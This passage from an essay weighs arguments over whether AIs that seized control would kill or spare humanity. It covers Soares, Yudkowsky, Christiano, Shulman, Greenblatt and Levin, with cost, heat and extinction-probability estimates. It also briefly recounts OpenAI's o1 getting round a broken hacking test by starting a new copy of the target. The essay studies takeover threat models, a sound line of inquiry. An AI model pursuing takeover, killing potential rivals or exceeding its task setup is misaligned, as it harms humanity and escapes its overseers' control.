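Soares's other main reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence. They would be no match for the first one, but they would have just shown that they could make one. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than protecting every machine against whatever they built next, or watching them closely enough to stop them. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. This killing would be deliberate, not a side effect.

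Soares does not expect trade to protect people for long. Horses became much less common after the car arrived, and people keep most of the remaining ones because they like them. He thinks an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their matter into a better trading partner.

### The billionaire and the $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare the Earth's sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, a billionaire worth $170 billion, for $77. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's wealth. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would refuse, and that offering him a biscuit in return would not help, because he could buy one for much less.

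Some readers thought this was a poor example because Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times the share of his wealth used in the comparison. They also thought people would have a more sympathetic case than someone asking for a gift, since they would be asking to keep something they already had. Another reader replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that humans might be only one of many groups with a claim on an AI's generosity, including earlier generations of AI that might want planets too.

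Yudkowsky says he is making the narrow point that a large fortune does not make its owner spend money on something he doesn't want. This is a good answer to anyone whose only argument is the size of the solar system. But it does not show that AIs would have no wish to keep people alive, and even a weak wish might be enough when doing so would take such a small share of their resources.

### What would it cost to spare people?

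Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research non-profit, made this objection in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thinks burning the biosphere would benefit it even less than the time saved by ignoring people's safety, and that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AIs' expansion by closer to a month than a year.

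A rough calculation shows why the AIs would lose so little in the long run by delaying. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies within about 17 billion light years. That distance shrinks by about one light year for every year of delay. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses three parts in 17 billion, or about one part in 6 billion, of everything the AIs could reach. A month's delay loses about one part in 70 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

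A trillionth of the world's annual economic output is about $100. Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in. If AIs had similarly mixed motives, a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources at stake.

He also thinks that rapid industrialisation is much more likely to kill people than a shell around the Sun. The timing supports him, since an economy running on fusion and doubling every year would overheat most of the Earth within about ten years but take about 40 years to collect even 4 per cent of the Sun's output.

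### When a tiny fraction is still too much

If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a month's delay would put around a third of a galaxy out of reach, which is a tiny fraction of the total but still some 30 billion stars. Whether an AI would give those up depends on how it weighs them against people. An AI willing to use a billionth of its resources on people, however large those resources turned out to be, would accept the delay, but one that put a fixed value on each person and each star might not.

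A reader of Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover gives an example of the second kind, an AI that loses one unit of value for each human death and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for itself. The reader thinks it would spare humanity, because 8 billion deaths outweigh what it could gain from the solar system. But if sparing people meant a month's delay, the AI would lose 30 trillion units to save 8 billion, so it would let everyone die.

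Delay also puts an AI at a much greater disadvantage during a conflict. A one-month pause leaves a rival about 6 per cent larger if the economy doubles every year, and a two-day pause leaves it 22 per cent larger if the economy doubles every week. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for resources, because each side might have to expand quickly or seize what people own to win. Soares doubts there would be a long struggle because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

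The share of their energy that AIs would have to use to feed people is also much larger at first. Feeding everyone on purified protein from hydrogen-fed bacteria would take about 10 terawatts. After eight doublings of energy use, when the heat would already be dangerous, that would be 0.2 per cent of the AI economy's supply, which is two million times larger than a billionth. The share would halve with each further doubling, but people need the food while the share is still relatively large.

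### Would slight concern be the right kind?

Christiano and Soares continued the argument in the discussion of another Soares essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano argues that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. Most people would like cows to get some of what cows want, and would not be satisfied if the cows were replaced with better-looking ones. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would have none of this attitude.

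Soares replies that even human kindness is less simple than this. If he could satisfy the wishes of all fish for $5, he might do so, but he would rather spend the money helping them become wiser creatures who understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might similarly change them into something it liked better. Christiano answers that a helper who sees that others hate the help will usually try something else, and can always leave them alone.

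Leaving people alone is harder for an AI whose factories are heating the planet, so a slightly kind AI would have to do something to help them. One reader also asks why an AI with a trace of kindness would not have a trace of cruelty. Christiano accepts that AIs might have preferences about people that conflict with human survival. He claims that preferences about people, good or bad, would matter more than the small gain from using people's resources.

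Replying to a reader, Soares also disputed that language models that seem to care about people are evidence against his view. He said that predicting how a caring person would sound is different from caring, and that any real concern would probably be for something slightly different from human welfare. A very capable AI could then satisfy that concern without keeping people alive.

### How cheaply could AIs guard survivors?

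Fear of a rival AI seems a weaker reason to kill survivors if they are easy to watch. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Soares's essay, argues that several superintelligent AI police officers per person would use little energy compared with what a human body needs. The officers could also run people's homes and equipment. If each officer used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, three for each of 8.3 billion people would need about 2.5 terawatts. Guarding 83 million survivors would take 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear reactors.

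Other readers suggest that an AI could simply take people's computer chips or destroy their industry, since people with hand tools could not build a superintelligence. Destroying industry would kill many people, but the estimates for farming without it suggest that billions could eventually live without industry if the climate stayed tolerable.

These proposals show that AIs would have the resources to leave people alive, but not that an indifferent AI would choose to. Guarding people would use resources every year, and killing everyone might use fewer. Shulman suggests that AIs might still have practical reasons to keep people alive, such as trade, scientific interest or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. Soares finds such reasons unconvincing. A weaker AI might also be unable to guard people reliably, and Christiano thinks it could kill many of them during a takeover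 because it had no safer way to win.

Shulman objects to predictions of near-certain death partly because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares agrees that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means it will be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely.

### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

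In Redwood Research's notes from September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die, on average, in a takeover by AIs that defied their developers' intentions. He puts the chance that such a takeover would cause human extinction within 300 years at 25 per cent. He would count it as a death if AIs altered someone's mind against their will so much that they became a very different person.

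| Cause after a takeover | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion comes mainly from a guess about AIs' motives. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect something in return from others who care, such as aliens they met later. He gives an 80 per cent chance that a slight reason would be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 per cent chance that AIs would avoid causing mass death through expansion for this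 reason. He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care a lot, and some might not want to expand quickly.

AIs that cared slightly about people might still fail to spare them if they were very impatient or racing one another. They might also never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

One reader accepts most of this reasoning but gives only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even slightly. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 per cent in the same multiplication gives a 12 per cent chance that concern for people prevents mass death. Disagreement about this one number, for which there is hardly any evidence, is therefore enough to make catastrophe more likely than survival.

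Greenblatt has changed his mind more than once. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that, if they did, they would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered the chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die to 20 per cent, and put the chance that more than half would die at 40 per cent. Christiano, in the same discussion, estimated a 50 per cent chance of billions of deaths. All of these are personal judgements, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

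Greenblatt's calculation doesn't include adaptability as a separate factor. He expects that AIs with complete power and no reason to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of expansion. But of the 25 percentage points he assigns to mass death from expansion, 10 are for outcomes in which some people survive. Their ability to feed and shelter themselves could be part of the reason, although he doesn't discuss it.

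### Would the outcome be nearly all or nearly none?

In 2026 Levin, a LessWrong writer, objected that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which AIs kill billions but leave billions alive. Levin argued that people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight back. They might defeat the AIs early, but if they failed, the AIs would have a reason to exterminate them. Levin also expects hospitals, armies and power grids to keep deaths low until these defences suddenly collapse, after which deaths would rise steeply.

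Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share of the people on board. Machines can also tolerate many climates that people cannot, so an AI that altered the planet would have little reason to stop at changes that killed only half of humanity.

Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living like zoo animals. These estimates cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin estimates that about 89 per cent of people die on average, while Greenblatt estimates 50 per cent. Neither figure comes from a model of how a takeover would unfold.

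The comparison with air crashes is weak, because everyone on a plane shares one impact, while famines have often killed 5 to 30 per cent of a population. Rising heat supports Levin better. Most of the world would still be habitable after seven doublings of energy use, but hardly any of it would be after ten. The planet would be in the range where about half of people die only briefly, unless energy use stopped growing at that point.

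If Levin is right that resistance leads to extermination, adaptability could make extermination less likely or more likely. People who could move somewhere cooler might have less reason to fight. But well-fed people with working industry could resist for longer, which might give the AIs more reason to kill them.

### What adaptation adds in three cases

How much difference human adaptability makes depends on what the AIs want.

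| What the AIs want | What happens to the Earth | What adaptation could add |
|---|---|---|
| A limited amount of industry | Warming levels off, at about 4 °C if growth stops after seven doublings | Survival for many people, perhaps billions |
| Endless growth, with no concern for people | The surface becomes too hot, and machines may later take the planet apart | A few more years, or perhaps decades in sealed shelters |
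| Endless growth, with slight concern for people | The surface may still become too hot | Time for the AIs to build shelters, and fewer people who need them |

Adaptation helps most if the AIs stop early, but Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think they would not. If a company's AI left to run on a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. In a 2024 hacking test, the target computer had failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 model found a way to start a new copy and read the answer from it. An AI that preferred to exert little effort might still build a more active one to do its work.

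The runaway example is less convincing for the years after a takeover, when no company would be left to replace a contented AI. For that stage, Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a hundred different goals probably has at least one that it could always advance with a little more energy. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about minds that nobody has yet examined.

All the AIs would have to stop expanding industry, since they share one atmosphere. If those running nine-tenths of industry stopped and the rest carried on, industry's total heat output would double after the remaining tenth had doubled about three and a half times. Greenblatt likewise expects a fast expansion if even some powerful AIs want one, unless the others restrain them.

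If the AIs cared nothing for people and their growth never stopped, moving to high ground would gain only a year or two at annual doubling. Sealed shelters could last longer, but they would eventually be in danger of the AIs taking the whole Earth apart. That would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which 4 per cent of the Sun's output could supply in six months. At the same growth rate, the AIs would have that much power about 30 years after the surface became uninhabitable. Mining could destroy a particular shelter much sooner. Under these assumptions, adaptation would probably delay the deaths of the last people but not prevent them.

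Adaptation could most change the outcome for everyone if the AI cared only slightly about people. Such an AI might keep people alive only in shelters. Greenblatt suggests that it might even copy their minds into computers, which he thinks could take only about a trillionth of its resources. It might have to slow its expansion to move billions of people into shelters before the heat killed them. If people could feed and cool themselves for an extra year, the AI could keep expanding and collect them later, so it wouldn't have to care about them as much to save them.

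Adaptation would also reduce the number of people who needed help. Feeding 83 million people on purified protein would take about 0.1 terawatts, a hundredth of the power needed to feed everyone. But if shelters kept a small group self-sufficient, an AI that cared only about preserving the human species might save that group and let billions die.

### Would adapted survivors be easier to ignore?

Feeding a thousand people on purified protein would take 1.2 megawatts, roughly one part in 4 billion of the energy used by an economy that had doubled eight times. The steel and gas they needed would be just as small a share. AIs would have little reason to attack these survivors for resources, unless the survivors lived on top of a gas field or a mine that the AIs wanted.

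The same people would look more dangerous as possible rivals. The electricity they used to make food could instead run several hundred of today's advanced AI chips. If they had saved a copy of a capable AI and the hardware to run it, they would not need to build a superintelligence from scratch. Their waste heat would make them easier to find, and a workshop that could make spare parts for food tanks might also repair weapons.

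Villagers farming by hand would have none of this equipment and would be much less of a threat. An AI that had taken the world's chips could probably ignore them. But their crops need a tolerable climate, which unlimited industrial growth would destroy. People with power stations, workshops and trained engineers would be best equipped to survive that growth, but an AI would also have the most reason to watch or kill them.

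Survivors could reduce the danger by giving up their advanced chips and letting the AIs inspect their shelters. Pumps and tanks can run on simple controls, so survivors could keep producing food without hardware that could run a rival AI. This would do little to protect them if killing them took less effort than inspecting their shelters. If the AI cared slightly about people, disarming in this way could remove one reason to kill them, and if it also supplied spare parts, they could live longer than their own stores allowed.
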